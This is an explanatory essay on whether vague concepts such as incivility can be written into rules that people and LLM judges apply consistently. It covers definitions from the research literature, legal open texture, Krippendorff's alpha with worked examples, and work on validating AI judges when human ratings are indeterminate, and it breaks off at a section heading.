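# Can vague normative concepts such as incivility be specified well enough for machines to enforce?

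## What does it take for a machine to enforce a concept such as incivility?

Incivility is speech that people judge to break the norms of respect in public discussion. Political scientists and communication researchers have tried for decades to measure it, which requires rules precise enough for different people to pick out the same remarks. Platforms and AI developers now face a similar problem when they write rules containing words such as "uncivil", "harmful" or "respectful" and have language models, the systems behind chatbots, apply them to people's posts or to other models' answers. Whether this works depends on the words as well as the models. If careful readers cannot agree on what counts as uncivil, it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to apply the rule correctly.

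### One remark, from policy to penalty

In experiments on televised political argument that Mutz and Reeves published in 2005, the uncivil version of an exchange included the line "You're really missing the point here, Neil" (quoted in Jamieson, Volinsky and colleagues, 2017, *The Political Uses and Abuses of Civility and Incivility*). One reader could fairly take this as a put-down aimed at a man by name, and another as ordinary, slightly blunt disagreement. Brooks and Geer, who tested campaign advertisements two years later, set a much higher threshold for incivility. Their uncivil messages included attacks such as "my gutless opponent".

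Suppose the remark is posted on a discussion site whose owners want a civil forum. They start with a general policy, such as Wikipedia's civility policy, under which editors should "always treat each other with consideration and respect". They then need a written rule specific enough for a stranger to apply. They might borrow the definition that Coe, Kenski and Rains used for newspaper comments in 2014: features of discussion that convey "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward the discussion forum ...". They add notes on what to include and exclude, with worked examples, and now have what researchers call a codebook. Much depends on the word "unnecessarily", because whoever applies the rule has to judge whether the writer could have made the point without "really", or without "Neil".

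People called coders then label comments by the rule. One coder marks the remark uncivil, another does not, and a third breaks the tie. The owners record the majority answer as the reference label, which they will later use to score other coders and machines. If they keep only that label, they lose the record that the coders split two to one.

Next, a language model reads the rule and a new comment and returns a verdict, which may rest on a probability. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes how a machine classifier assigns each item a probability of belonging to a class, so somebody has to choose the probability at which the label switches, and that choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Site owners who especially want to avoid false accusations will set that threshold high. If the comment is labelled "uncivil", the site's software hides it and sends its author a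 notice saying so. A remark that divided its readers now looks the same as sustained abuse. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this the loss of residuals: a system forces borderline cases into definite labels, and the people who rely on it can no longer see that those cases were borderline.

### Why readers split

Readers can disagree about the Neil remark for quite different reasons, and a longer rule cures some of them better than others.

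One is vagueness, where a word has a single meaning with a blurred edge. The standard example is "tall". Égré illustrates it with a threshold that varies instead of staying fixed. Let the height t at which "tall" begins follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man of height x counts as tall is then the probability that t falls below x:

P(tall | x) = P(t < x) = Φ((x − 180) / 5),

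where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 175 cm the probability is about 16%, at 180 cm it is 50%, and at 185 cm about 84%. There are clear cases at both ends and no height at which shortness stops.

"Uncivil" is vague in much the same way, even after everyone agrees that it means disrespect towards another participant. The following remarks get gradually harsher: "I read it differently, Neil"; "I think you're missing the point, Neil"; "You're really missing the point here, Neil"; "You always miss the point, Neil"; "You're too dim to see the point, Neil". Most readers would accept the first and object to the last, but they would struggle to defend drawing the line at any particular point. Incivility also has no single scale like centimetres, so readers have to combine the tone, the use of the name, the absence of an insult and whatever else they notice, and two equally strict readers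 may weigh these differently. Égré calls such terms multidimensional and says that vague meaning often leaves room for permissible disagreement, in which neither side is mistaken. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold instead that a sharp boundary exists but we don't know where it is. That view is controversial, and it would give a rule-writer little practical help, since nobody could look up the boundary.

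A term is ambiguous when it has several meanings. Some scholars use "incivility" to mean rudeness to the person one is talking to, while Papacharissi, whom Jamieson and colleagues quote, uses it to mean disrespect for the collective traditions of democracy. The Neil remark might be uncivil in the first sense but is surely harmless in the second, whereas a courteous comment proposing to take the vote away from a religious minority would be uncivil only in the second. A rule-writer can resolve this ambiguity by saying which meaning applies. Égré treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the rival meanings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") instead of far apart like the two meanings of "bat". The distance matters a great deal for drafting, because a rule that picks one of several distant meanings can still be vague. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues,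 a policy may specify that "harmful" covers emotional harm and excludes physical or reputational harm, but its readers will still face cases where they cannot tell whether the harm is enough.

Whether a remark counts as uncivil also depends on context. Cicero won wide praise for a speech in which he called his adversary Piso a monster, a butcher and a gelded pig, although Roman convention required a very different manner among friends. In the Mutz and Reeves experiments, the speakers raised their voices, interrupted without apologising and rolled their eyes, none of which would appear in a typed comment. A judge who sees only one line of text also can't tell whether the other speaker had just said something worse.

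A rule's purpose is part of the context needed to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses a 1951 English case in which a man named Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down a road, where the law forbade vehicles without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal judges reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament had meant to protect road surfaces and that the coop was a vehicle for that purpose. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means, but they disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word. Considering a rule's purpose can make even an easy case uncertain. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the legal theorist Lon Fuller's question of whether a rule against vehicles in a park would exclude a working military truck that patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal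 as a war memorial. Similarly, a moderator has to decide whether a rule against obscene insults applies to someone who quotes one in order to report it.

Fuller was answering H.L.A. Hart, who called the general problem "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (1961), a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that any general rule has plain cases but will at some point prove indeterminate, often when a case arises that its makers never imagined. He adds that rules of interpretation cannot remove this indeterminacy because they need interpreting themselves.

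### Contested, or only confused?

People may also disagree because they hold rival but defensible views of what a concept is for. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explained this with an imaginary sport a little like skittles. The team that plays best is the champion, but nobody keeps score and there are no official judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters maintain that theirs is how the game should be played. They know the others disagree and have respectable reasons for their own view, but no general principle can settle the dispute.

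Gallie used the example to define essentially contested concepts. Such a concept appraises an achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently by importance. The achievement also changes with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. People who use the concept recognise that others use it differently, and they argue for their own use over rival ones. Gallie's real-world examples were art, democracy, social justice and religious adherence.

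Civility meets these conditions fairly well, though it is not on that list. A reader who cares most about courteous tone may well condemn the Neil remark. But Bohman and Richardson, also quoted by Jamieson and colleagues, say the point of civility is to engage other people as capable of revising their goals, and on that view telling Neil that he has missed the point could be a way of taking him seriously. The well-known attacks on civility are a slightly different matter. Randall Kennedy, who defends fighting "even rudely" for good policies, can agree with his opponents about which remarks are rude and still reject the norm. John Stuart Mill's complaint in *On Liberty* is more directly about how the norm is applied. He says that people condemn invective against the prevailing opinion but praise the same invective as "honest zeal" when its target is an unpopular one.

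Gallie recognized that people who seem to dispute a concept may just be confused, using one word for several different things. To exclude such cases, Gallie required that all sides trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and that their rivalry plausibly help to sustain or develop what was good in it. Civility less clearly meets these conditions. Some people might take parliamentary decorum as the model and others everyday manners, and neither group would obviously accept the other's. If "uncivil" is a confused term, a rule-writer should be able to resolve much of the dispute by splitting it into two labels. But splitting a contested term will satisfy nobody, because each side wants the word for its own meaning.

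Some evidence suggests that people share a core idea of incivility. Jamieson and a team at the Annenberg Public Policy Center studied what hosts on Fox, MSNBC and CNN called uncivil. The hosts agreed on several kinds of act, including comparing an opponent to Hitler, using the language of violence, and accusing a president of the opposing party of lying, as Representative Wilson did with the words "You lie". But they differed in whose offences they noticed. MSNBC and CNN hosts were more likely to decry comparisons of Obama to Hitler, while Fox hosts more often criticised Nazi analogies aimed at the Republican governor Scott Walker. This is agreement among professional commentators about broad kinds of act, and it does not show how often they would agree on single remarks. It does suggest that some apparent disputes about the concept are about whom to accuse.

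### AI judges and what people use them for

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that decides whether a text, or another model's response, meets a written rule. Engineers often reserve the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for models that grade other models' output, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use it for models that moderate hate speech or mark students' work. One of their examples is OpenAI's proposed test for political bias, in which a judge model grades ChatGPT's answers against a detailed rubric. The rubric contains terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions interpret differently.

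A specification is the set of written rules that an AI judge applies or that a developer trains a model to follow. It may be a paragraph of platform policy, a grading rubric, or a longer document that developers call a constitution or model spec. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model criticises its own outputs against written general principles, so people need to rank fewer answers.

Human moderators and courts also turn vague words into yes-or-no decisions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways: they are cheap to use and always available, so one reading spreads across a huge number of cases; people tend to treat their polished answers as final; and their verdicts typically lack the identifiable authors, traceable reasons and route of appeal that institutions usually have. A platform could supply a named author and an appeal route, so the last difference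 has more to do with how models are currently deployed than with language models themselves.

Developers and platforms use the verdicts in two ways. A concept is a training target when developers use its labels or scores to change a model's behaviour. For example, a developer might have an AI judge score thousands of a chatbot's draft replies for incivility, then adjust the chatbot to produce fewer uncivil ones. A concept is an enforcement target when someone uses it to act on particular people or texts, for example by removing a post.

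The same mistake does different damage in training and in enforcement. If the Neil remark is a chatbot's draft and the judge wrongly condemns it, no one has been harmed yet. Scattered errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in training, though a consistent bias will affect everyone who talks to the model. Enforcement errors do not cancel in that way, because leaving up someone else's insult does not make up for removing the comment by Neil's critic. The critic can also reasonably ask why the comment was removed, and no one is in that position during training.

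### What "well enough" means

A rule against incivility must be one that different judges apply alike, and it must also capture the concept of incivility. Consistency is the most familiar test, and researchers have coefficients for measuring it, but a rule can be consistent without capturing the concept. Suppose a site defined as uncivil any comment containing one of fifty listed insults. Every coder and every machine would return nearly the same labels, but they would allow "You always miss the point, Neil" and flag a user who quoted an insult to report it. Hart described the legal version of this mistake, in which officials freeze the meaning of a general term to gain certainty and end up "blindly prejudging" cases whose details they cannot yet know.

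Agreement among AI judges can also mislead, because models that share training data could agree for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if every judge model interpreted a disputed principle the same way, this might be more troubling than open disagreement, because it would create the illusion that only one reading was possible.

People bound by a rule need to be able to foresee how it will be applied and to accept the results. A rule against "whatever a reasonable participant would find disrespectful" stays close to the ordinary idea of incivility, but whoever wrote the Neil remark could not have known beforehand how it would be judged. Hart saw the same problem in negligence law, under which people must take "reasonable care" and may learn only afterwards, from a court, what that required of them. Legal philosophers have long worried about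 such retroactive burdens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a vague law does not determine a borderline case, the judge has to treat someone as having had a liability that was not determinately theirs at the time. Hart also described a partial remedy. A legislature that requires something as vague as a "fair rate" can withhold penalties until an agency that knows the industry has specified what counts as one.

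Getting users to accept a moderator's decisions is harder than making those decisions predictable. Users may predict every decision perfectly and still resent them, as Mill's dissenters would have done. It is reasonable to require that a person on the losing side could recognise the verdict as an honest application of a rule that also binds their opponents. No rule would pass if everyone had to like every verdict. A list of fifty banned insults might meet the more reasonable requirement better than a subtler standard would, which is one reason crude rules survive.

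### Incivility as a test case

Incivility is a useful case because many researchers have tried to define it and have recorded how much their coders agreed. They have used real and invented comments and a wide range of definitions. The political scientist Virginia Sapiro remarked that drawing a tidy definition from the literature would take "an advanced degree in alchemy". Few other words in AI specifications have a comparable research record.

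Incivility may be a misleading guide to other concepts, in either direction. Some ought to be easier to specify. Hart observed that lawmakers can forbid killing by a fairly plain rule because few circumstances change our view of it, and the same is probably true, to some degree, of direct threats of violence. Other concepts look harder. Readers can find much of what makes a remark uncivil in the remark and its thread, but whether advice is harmful depends on what somebody later does with it. A principle such as choosing the answer "less risky for humanity in the long run", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite from work on constitutional training, requires a forecast as well as a value judgment. Many of the examples that Jamieson and colleagues collect also come from American politics and media, where the parties have long accused each other of incivility. And a coder's label in a research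 project has no consequences for the commenter. Once a label can get a post removed, people have a motive to write up to the edge of the rule, and the share of borderline cases may well rise.

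## How is disagreement between human judges measured, and what does it mean?

Two coders can agree on most of their labels without understanding the rule. Suppose two coders know that 5% of a site's posts are uncivil, and each marks 5% of the posts as uncivil at random. They will agree on about 90% of the posts, because both call nearly everything civil. A study's report of 90% agreement therefore doesn't show whether the coders found the same uncivil posts or mostly labeled the same posts civil.

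Researchers have invented many corrections for this. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, mention an earlier survey that compared 43 measures of agreement, most suited only to two coders. They recommend that communication researchers adopt Krippendorff's alpha as their standard measure, because it works for any number of coders and even when some labels are missing.

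### Alpha, worked by hand

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines the coefficient as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the researcher observes and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the posts. Perfect agreement gives 1, and labelling at random gives about 0.

Take two coders and 100 posts. Both coders call 10 of the posts uncivil and 80 civil. They split on the remaining 10, with each coder saying "uncivil" on five of them. The observed disagreement is 10/100, or 0.10. To get the expected disagreement, pool all 200 labels (30 "uncivil" and 170 "civil"), ignore which post each one came from, and draw two at random. The probability that they differ is

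Dₑ = 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.256,

so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, or about 0.61.

In a rougher forum, the same coders might agree that 45 posts are uncivil and 45 are civil, and again split on 10. They would still agree on 90% of the posts. But the pool would now hold 100 labels of each kind. Two labels drawn at random would differ about half the time, so alpha would rise to about 0.80.

| Both say uncivil | Both say civil | Split | Raw agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
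|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.503 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.256 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.095 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the coders never agree that a post is uncivil, and alpha drops slightly below zero even though nine in ten labels still match.

The three rows differ only in prevalence, meaning how common the category is. When incivility is rare, coders would agree on most posts by chance, so the same ten disputes lower the chance-corrected score more. This reflects something a site owner would care about, though people sometimes treat it as a quirk of the formula. When one coder calls a post uncivil, the other agrees only two times in three on the quieter forum, compared with nine in ten on the rougher one. An author whose post a moderator removes therefore has more reason to complain on the quieter forum, even though the overall percentage of agreement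 is the same.

Prevalence does make it risky to compare alphas across studies. Let p be the share of some population of readers who would call a given post uncivil. Two random readers of that post will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If we average this over all the posts and divide by the chance disagreement, 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p, then with many readers and many posts alpha reduces to

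α = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

Alpha is high when posts differ sharply in how many readers object to them. If half the posts have a p of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, alpha is 0.81. If half have a p of 0.7 and half 0.3, it is 0.16. The same readers using the same codebook could produce both results. A researcher who tests a codebook on hand-picked clear examples will therefore get a higher alpha than typical posts would give, which is one reason Hayes and Krippendorff require the test posts to be roughly a random sample of the material under study.

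The result also depends on how researchers count disagreements. For labels on a scale, they can weight larger gaps more heavily, so that "very uncivil" against "civil" counts as a bigger disagreement than "very uncivil" against "uncivil". In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive a political challenger appeared. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation used the order of the scale and 0.48 when it treated every mismatch equally, because most disagreements were only one step apart. If a platform later divides such a scale into "remove" and "keep", one-step disagreements across the cutoff count as full disagreements.

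### Where 0.80 and 0.667 come from

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as good enough and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as adequate for tentative conclusions. Both thresholds come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. For example, *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a tutorial on computing the coefficient, reports an alpha of 0.634 as falling short of "Krippendorff's cut-off point of 0.667". Computational linguists use similar thresholds for kappa, a related statistic.

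In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff argues that high agreement between coders is desirable because unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. Hayes and Krippendorff add that it isn't enough for coders to agree more often than chance would predict, because that is a very low standard. The researcher has to ask whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the planned analysis.

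These are good reasons for caution, but they don't justify 0.80 or 0.667 in particular. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how the labels will be used, and Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum alpha should depend on the research problem. In their newspaper example, they estimate a risk of about 1% that the true alpha is below 0.70 and about 95% that it is below 0.80. The same ratings are therefore safely reliable for a purpose that requires 0.70, but almost certainly inadequate for one that requires 0.80. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.81. A study that reports an alpha of 0.76 from 40 articles without an interval gives readers a false sense of precision.

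### What happens to the disagreements that are left

Researchers who miss the cut-off usually revise the codebook, retrain the coders and try again on new texts. Once they pass, they tend to ignore the remaining disagreements. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) do not object to training coders or using coefficients, but they argue in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that ignoring these disagreements is unsafe unless agreement is nearly perfect. Usually, a single coder labels the remaining texts, several coders negotiate informally, or the researcher averages their labels, and each of these choices can change the final result.

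On the quieter forum, the coders agreed that 10 of the 100 posts were uncivil and split on 10 more. The reported rate of incivility is 10% if a supervisor settles every split as "civil" and 20% if the supervisor settles them all as "uncivil". Alpha is 0.61 either way, because the researcher computes it before the supervisor settles the splits. On the rougher forum, the same number of splits could move the rate only between 45% and 55%.

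Averaging the coders' labels doesn't solve the problem. In a worked example, Grimmer and colleagues suppose that 70% of a set of documents truly belong to a category. One coder correctly labels 80% of the documents inside the category and 80% of those outside it, while another correctly labels 90% of each. The first coder will put 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the documents in the category, the second will put 66% there, and the average is 64%. The errors don't cancel because the larger category has more documents to mislabel. Grimmer and colleagues would replace the single estimate with a range. Assuming that the coders are as accurate as their 70% agreement rate allows, the range is roughly 70% to 76%, which excludes the 64% average.

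A cut-off on alpha gives some protection against this, more than a cut-off on raw agreement would. Suppose 10% of posts are truly uncivil, and two coders each label 98% of posts correctly and make their errors independently. Their alpha is about 0.81, high enough to pass the cut-off, but they report that 11.6% of posts are uncivil, about a sixth more than the true share.

The correction is harder to justify when the concept is incivility. Grimmer and colleagues assume that every document has a true category, and that when most coders agree on a category, it is the true one. This is reasonable for a category like "mentions a tax increase", but with a remark like "You're really missing the point here, Neil", it is hard to say what the coders would be right or wrong about unless the codebook already settles whether such remarks are uncivil.

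Errors that coders share are worse still, because they don't lower alpha. *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* (Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier, 2023) distinguishes random slips from one coder's habitual bias and from biases that all the coders share. Shared bias can come from a gap in the codebook, or from coders growing used to harsh language together over weeks of work. If everyone on the team has stopped noticing sarcasm, they will agree that a sarcastic post is civil even if newcomers would find it insulting. Incivility is one of the paper's examples of a concept that coders judge by their own standards; one coder may call a comment uncivil and another call it merely impolite.

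Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, show that machine learning can tolerate data with low reliability provided the disagreement looks like random noise. Random mistakes give a program no pattern to learn. But if one coder always marks sarcasm as uncivil and the others never do, the program can learn that habit just as it learns the real signs of incivility. If the same coder labelled the test posts, the program will score well for reproducing the habit, and its measured performance will look better than it should. Alpha may be exactly the same as in a project where the coders only made random mistakes because they were tired.

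Oschatz and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by simulation. They generated sets of 1,000 documents with known labels, gave five artificial coders different kinds of error, and compared the coders' agreement with the accuracy of the results. They recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 for training data and warn researchers to avoid systematic errors "at all costs". The warning is necessary because coders who share a bias can still reach that alpha.

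### The same alpha from different causes

Alpha measures how much coders disagree, but not why. On the quieter forum, alpha is 0.61 whatever the reason the two coders split on ten posts. They might have lost concentration at different moments, one might be stricter, or both might have thought either label was defensible and picked one because the form required it.

Alpha would stay at 0.61 even if the same coder had said "uncivil" in all ten disputes, because it is calculated from everyone's pooled labels, without regard to who gave which. Yet such a one-sided pattern would strongly suggest that the coders draw the line in different places. Cohen's kappa, a popular alternative, keeps the two coders' totals separate, but it rises slightly when the disagreement is one-sided. It is 0.608 when the disputes divide five and five, and 0.615 when one coder said "uncivil" in all ten. Hayes and Krippendorff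 criticise kappa for this, since systematic disagreement should not improve a measure of reliability.

In a chapter on agreement between annotators, Artstein warns that a single overall coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore these differences, as well as to accept or reject a coding scheme.

It helps to distinguish three causes of disagreement about a vague word. The first is rater error, where a rater would withdraw the label after careful rereading, for example because they missed the word "not" or clicked the wrong button. The second is a difference of standard, which remains after careful rereading because the raters draw the line in different places. The third arises when a rater finds two answers reasonable but the form accepts only one. Such a rater may answer "civil" today and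 "uncivil" next week without having changed their mind or made a mistake.

Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. More care or more coders will reduce the effect of rater error. If coders apply different standards, hiring more of them won't remove the disagreement, and a majority vote will only hide it. If the form causes disagreement by forcing answers, the researcher can redesign it.

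### Splitting a rating into its parts

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, turn this distinction into a model. They start from the response set, which is all the answers that a rater considers reasonable for an item. For a yes-or-no question about incivility there are three possible response sets: only "uncivil", only "civil", or both. Their equation is

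O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* describes how the population divides among the three response sets when everyone reads carefully. E is a table of the probabilities that a rater who holds one response set reports another by mistake. F is a table of the probabilities that raters pick each answer when they must choose only one. O is the percentage of raters who ticked each box, which is the result a researcher normally sees.

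Suppose 100 people read the Neil remark. Twenty find only "uncivil" reasonable, 40 find only "civil" reasonable, and 40 would accept either. The form makes them choose one, and 10 of the 40 who would accept either choose "uncivil", so the researcher counts 30 votes for "uncivil". The count would also be 30 for a second remark that 30 readers find plainly uncivil and 70 find plainly civil. Yet 60 readers would accept "uncivil" for the Neil remark, and only 30 would accept it for the second. If one in ten readers in each group ticks the wrong box for the second remark, its count rises to 34 even though nobody's opinion has changed.

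A researcher who has only the forced answers can't tell these situations apart, because Guerdan and colleagues prove that many different mixtures of response sets fit the same answers. They describe the missing information with a single number, β, the chance that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the Neil remark, 30 of the 70 people who answered "civil" would also have accepted "uncivil", so β is about 0.43. For the other remark, β is zero.

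The model assumes that all raters have the same error rates and the same habits for choosing when in doubt, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption seems doubtful for incivility, where a trained coder may have been told to mark unclear posts "civil" and a crowd worker may follow a hunch.

They tested how this could affect the choice of an AI judge, using Civil Comments, a public set of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. Toxicity is closely related to incivility, though raters may understand it differently. Five commercial language models served as judges. Such models are usually chosen by hit rate, which is how often a model's answer matches the most common human answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest hit rate. The researchers then asked which model would most often make the same allow-or-suppress decision as the human population,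 counting everyone who would accept the label "toxic".

The best choice of model depended on β, the share of people answering "not toxic" who would also have accepted "toxic". Sonnet, which the usual method selects, was the best choice up to a β of 20%. At 30%, Mistral Small was best, and choosing Sonnet instead reduced consistency with human decisions by 34.5%. Estimates of how common toxicity is were more sensitive to β. When a comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, raising β from zero to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

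The 34% figure depends on an assumed β, because the human raters in Civil Comments gave only one answer each and their real β was unknown. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of values. To argue that 30% was plausible, they asked the models for both response sets and single answers and calculated each model's β. It was 0.32 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, the two models closest to the human ratings, but between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three. This is fairly weak evidence about people, since a model could match their single answers but have a different β.

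The later conference paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to 11 rating tasks and nine models and found losses of up to 31%. The results still support the main claim that a judge can look best on forced answers and yet be a poor choice for the decisions people want it to make.

Researchers have little reason to guess when they can easily offer a "maybe" option and define when to use it, or ask raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. If raters have already given forced answers, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset of items. In their experiments, 100 items with both kinds worked almost as well as full information. However, ticking several answers may take raters more effort, and some will probably tick both boxes to avoid thinking about a difficult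 post.

### Asking for an opinion or asking for a ruling

Whether disagreement is a problem also depends on what the researcher asked raters to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) describe two ways to set up a labelling project. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own view, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a stated standard, whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues want dataset builders to choose one approach and state which they chose.

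Suppose a survey asks 1,000 members of a forum, "Do you find this remark uncivil?" and 400 say yes. If the members read the remark properly, none of them is wrong. This gives an estimate of 0.4 for p in that population, and an alpha well below 0.667 might accurately reflect a divided community. Training the members until they agreed would destroy the information the survey was meant to collect.

Now suppose the question is, "Does this remark break rule 4, which prohibits insults aimed at another participant?" A member who dislikes rule 4 should still be able to answer. If 40% say yes and 60% say no, either some of them misread the remark or the rule, or the rule doesn't settle the case. Unlike in the survey, members aren't entitled to their own answers, so the same alpha now indicates a possible problem with the codebook.

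Many incivility codebooks mix a stated standard with the coder's own opinion. The definition by Coe, Kenski and Rains gives a standard, but coders have to use their own opinion to apply the word "unnecessarily". When two coders disagree about that word, the project's leader can't tell whether one of them has misapplied the definition or both have followed it. A more prescriptive version might tell coders to mark a remark civil whenever they can imagine a polite speaker making it. Coders would then agree more often, but the leader would have made a decision about incivility that coders had previously made for themselves, and would need to defend it.

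This affects how a project should use a majority vote. In a prescriptive project, the vote is evidence about what the rule requires, and careful argument could show that the majority is wrong, whereas in a descriptive project the vote shows only which view more raters hold. Without a record of which question the raters answered, later users of a dataset have to guess what a disputed label means.

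### How to tell an error from a difference of standard

The most direct way to check whether disagreement comes from slips is to give the same person the same post again. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability, which is whether a process gives the same result when repeated, from reproducibility, which is whether different people following the same instructions get the same result. Projects usually measure only reproducibility. If two coders share a standard and slip equally often, each should disagree with the other about as often as with their own earlier labels. If each coder instead reverses 4% of their labels after a month, while the two of them disagree on 10% of posts, slips alone would explain less than half of the disagreement.

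Comparing a coder's first and second answers can mislead. Coders may remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Someone who finds both labels reasonable may switch between them, and this will look like error unless the form lets them tick both. A coder who has misunderstood an exclusion rule will misapply it the same way both times. So coders should do the second reading carefully, with the codebook open, and be asked for their reasons.

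Researchers can apply the same check to AI judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that such judges had low consistency when rating the same text across repeated runs. A team that compares one run of a judge with one human label may therefore attribute a disagreement to different standards when it is partly due to the judge's inconsistency. A judge that gives identical answers every time may still be wrong, like the coder who consistently applies a misunderstood rule.

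After both coders have labelled a batch, a researcher can learn more about why they disagreed by asking them to explain the labels on which they differed. A coder who says "I didn't see that she was quoting someone" has made an error and will usually withdraw the label at once. A coder who says "I count sarcasm, and you don't" is applying a different standard, possibly because the codebook never mentions sarcasm. If a coder says "I could have gone either way", the project needs a different coding form. The project should keep the original labels and note why each coder changed, because coders may give way to the more senior or more stubborn person in the room. Alpha has to be calculated from the labels they gave before the discussion, since Hayes and Krippendorff require coders to work independently. An alpha of 0.95 calculated afterwards would mostly reflect agreement the coders reached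 by talking.

When there are too many disputes to discuss, a researcher can look for patterns in them. If the coders of the ten split posts were equally likely to err by mistake in either direction, the chance that the same coder would say "uncivil" on all ten is only 2 in 1,024. Such a result therefore suggests that one coder is stricter or has misread the rule, and a second reading can help to show which. With many raters, the researcher can also compare groups, such as crowd workers with trained coders, or supporters of different parties. Random mistakes should be spread across all kinds of posts, so if two groups disagree mainly over sarcasm, or over swearing among friends, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

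But a gap between two groups' ratings doesn't prove that each group has a standard it would defend. Oschatz and colleagues point out that coders may judge messages from politicians on their own side more favourably. Supporters of two parties could state the same rule about insults and each apply it less strictly to their own side. Researchers can check for this by showing some raters a remark as it stands and others the same remark with the parties swapped. If the ratings change with the party, the researchers can show the raters both versions and ask whether they still want to keep their answers.

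## Why do people disagree about what is uncivil?

Even the researchers who study incivility define it in ways that give opposite verdicts on the same comment.

### Five definitions and four comments

The political scientist Diana Mutz defines incivility as "communication that violates the norms of politeness for a given culture" (quoted in Muddiman, 2017, *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*). The definition builds on politeness theory, which starts from people's wish to protect their public image, or "face". An insult such as "You're an idiot, Neil" threatens face and is uncivil in most settings. But giving orders and expressing disagreement also threaten face, so anyone who adopts this definition has to decide how much of a threat makes a remark uncivil.

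Papacharissi would call that remark rude but not uncivil, because uncivil messages "threaten a collective founded on democratic norms", for instance by denying other people their rights or stereotyping a group. A courteous attack on voting rights, such as "With respect, people of Neil's faith shouldn't have a vote", is uncivil by this standard but might be civil by Mutz's.

Coe, Kenski and Rains define incivility in terms of an "unnecessarily disrespectful tone" and count profanity as one form of it, so they would probably mark "Fix the damn road" as uncivil. Mutz's definition refers to the norms of a particular culture. By that standard, the same comment would be acceptable on a forum where everybody swears.

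Muddiman distinguishes two levels of incivility. The personal level covers impoliteness, such as insults, shouting and obscene language. The public level covers breaches of the norms of democratic debate, such as refusing to compromise or spreading misinformation. "We won't work with Neil's party on this bill, whatever it offers" is uncivil at the public level even though it contains no rude words. Papacharissi classed non-cooperation as mere impoliteness, while other scholars put it in a separate category.

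Rossini, a communication researcher, uses "incivility" for heated or foul-mouthed speech and "intolerance" for speech that denies individuals or groups moral respect. Papacharissi draws a similar distinction between bad manners and something more serious, but uses "uncivil" for the more serious kind.

The table applies the five definitions to these comments. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

| Comment | Mutz | Coe, Kenski and Rains | Papacharissi | Muddiman | Rossini |
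|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot, Neil" | Uncivil | Uncivil | Only rude | Uncivil (personal) | Uncivil |
| "With respect, people of Neil's faith shouldn't have a vote" | Civil in manner | Unclear | Uncivil | Uncivil (public) | Intolerant |
| "Fix the damn road" | Depends on the forum | Uncivil | Only rude | Uncivil (personal) | Uncivil |
| "We won't work with Neil's party on this bill, whatever it offers" | Civil | Probably civil | Only rude | Uncivil (public) | Civil |

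No comment gets the same verdict under all five definitions. If a site's rule is just "be civil", each moderator has to choose a definition, and two careful moderators may choose differently. The site's owners can prevent this by naming a definition, or by using two labels, as Rossini does, which would let them allow swearing but ban attacks on people's rights.

### What most people call uncivil

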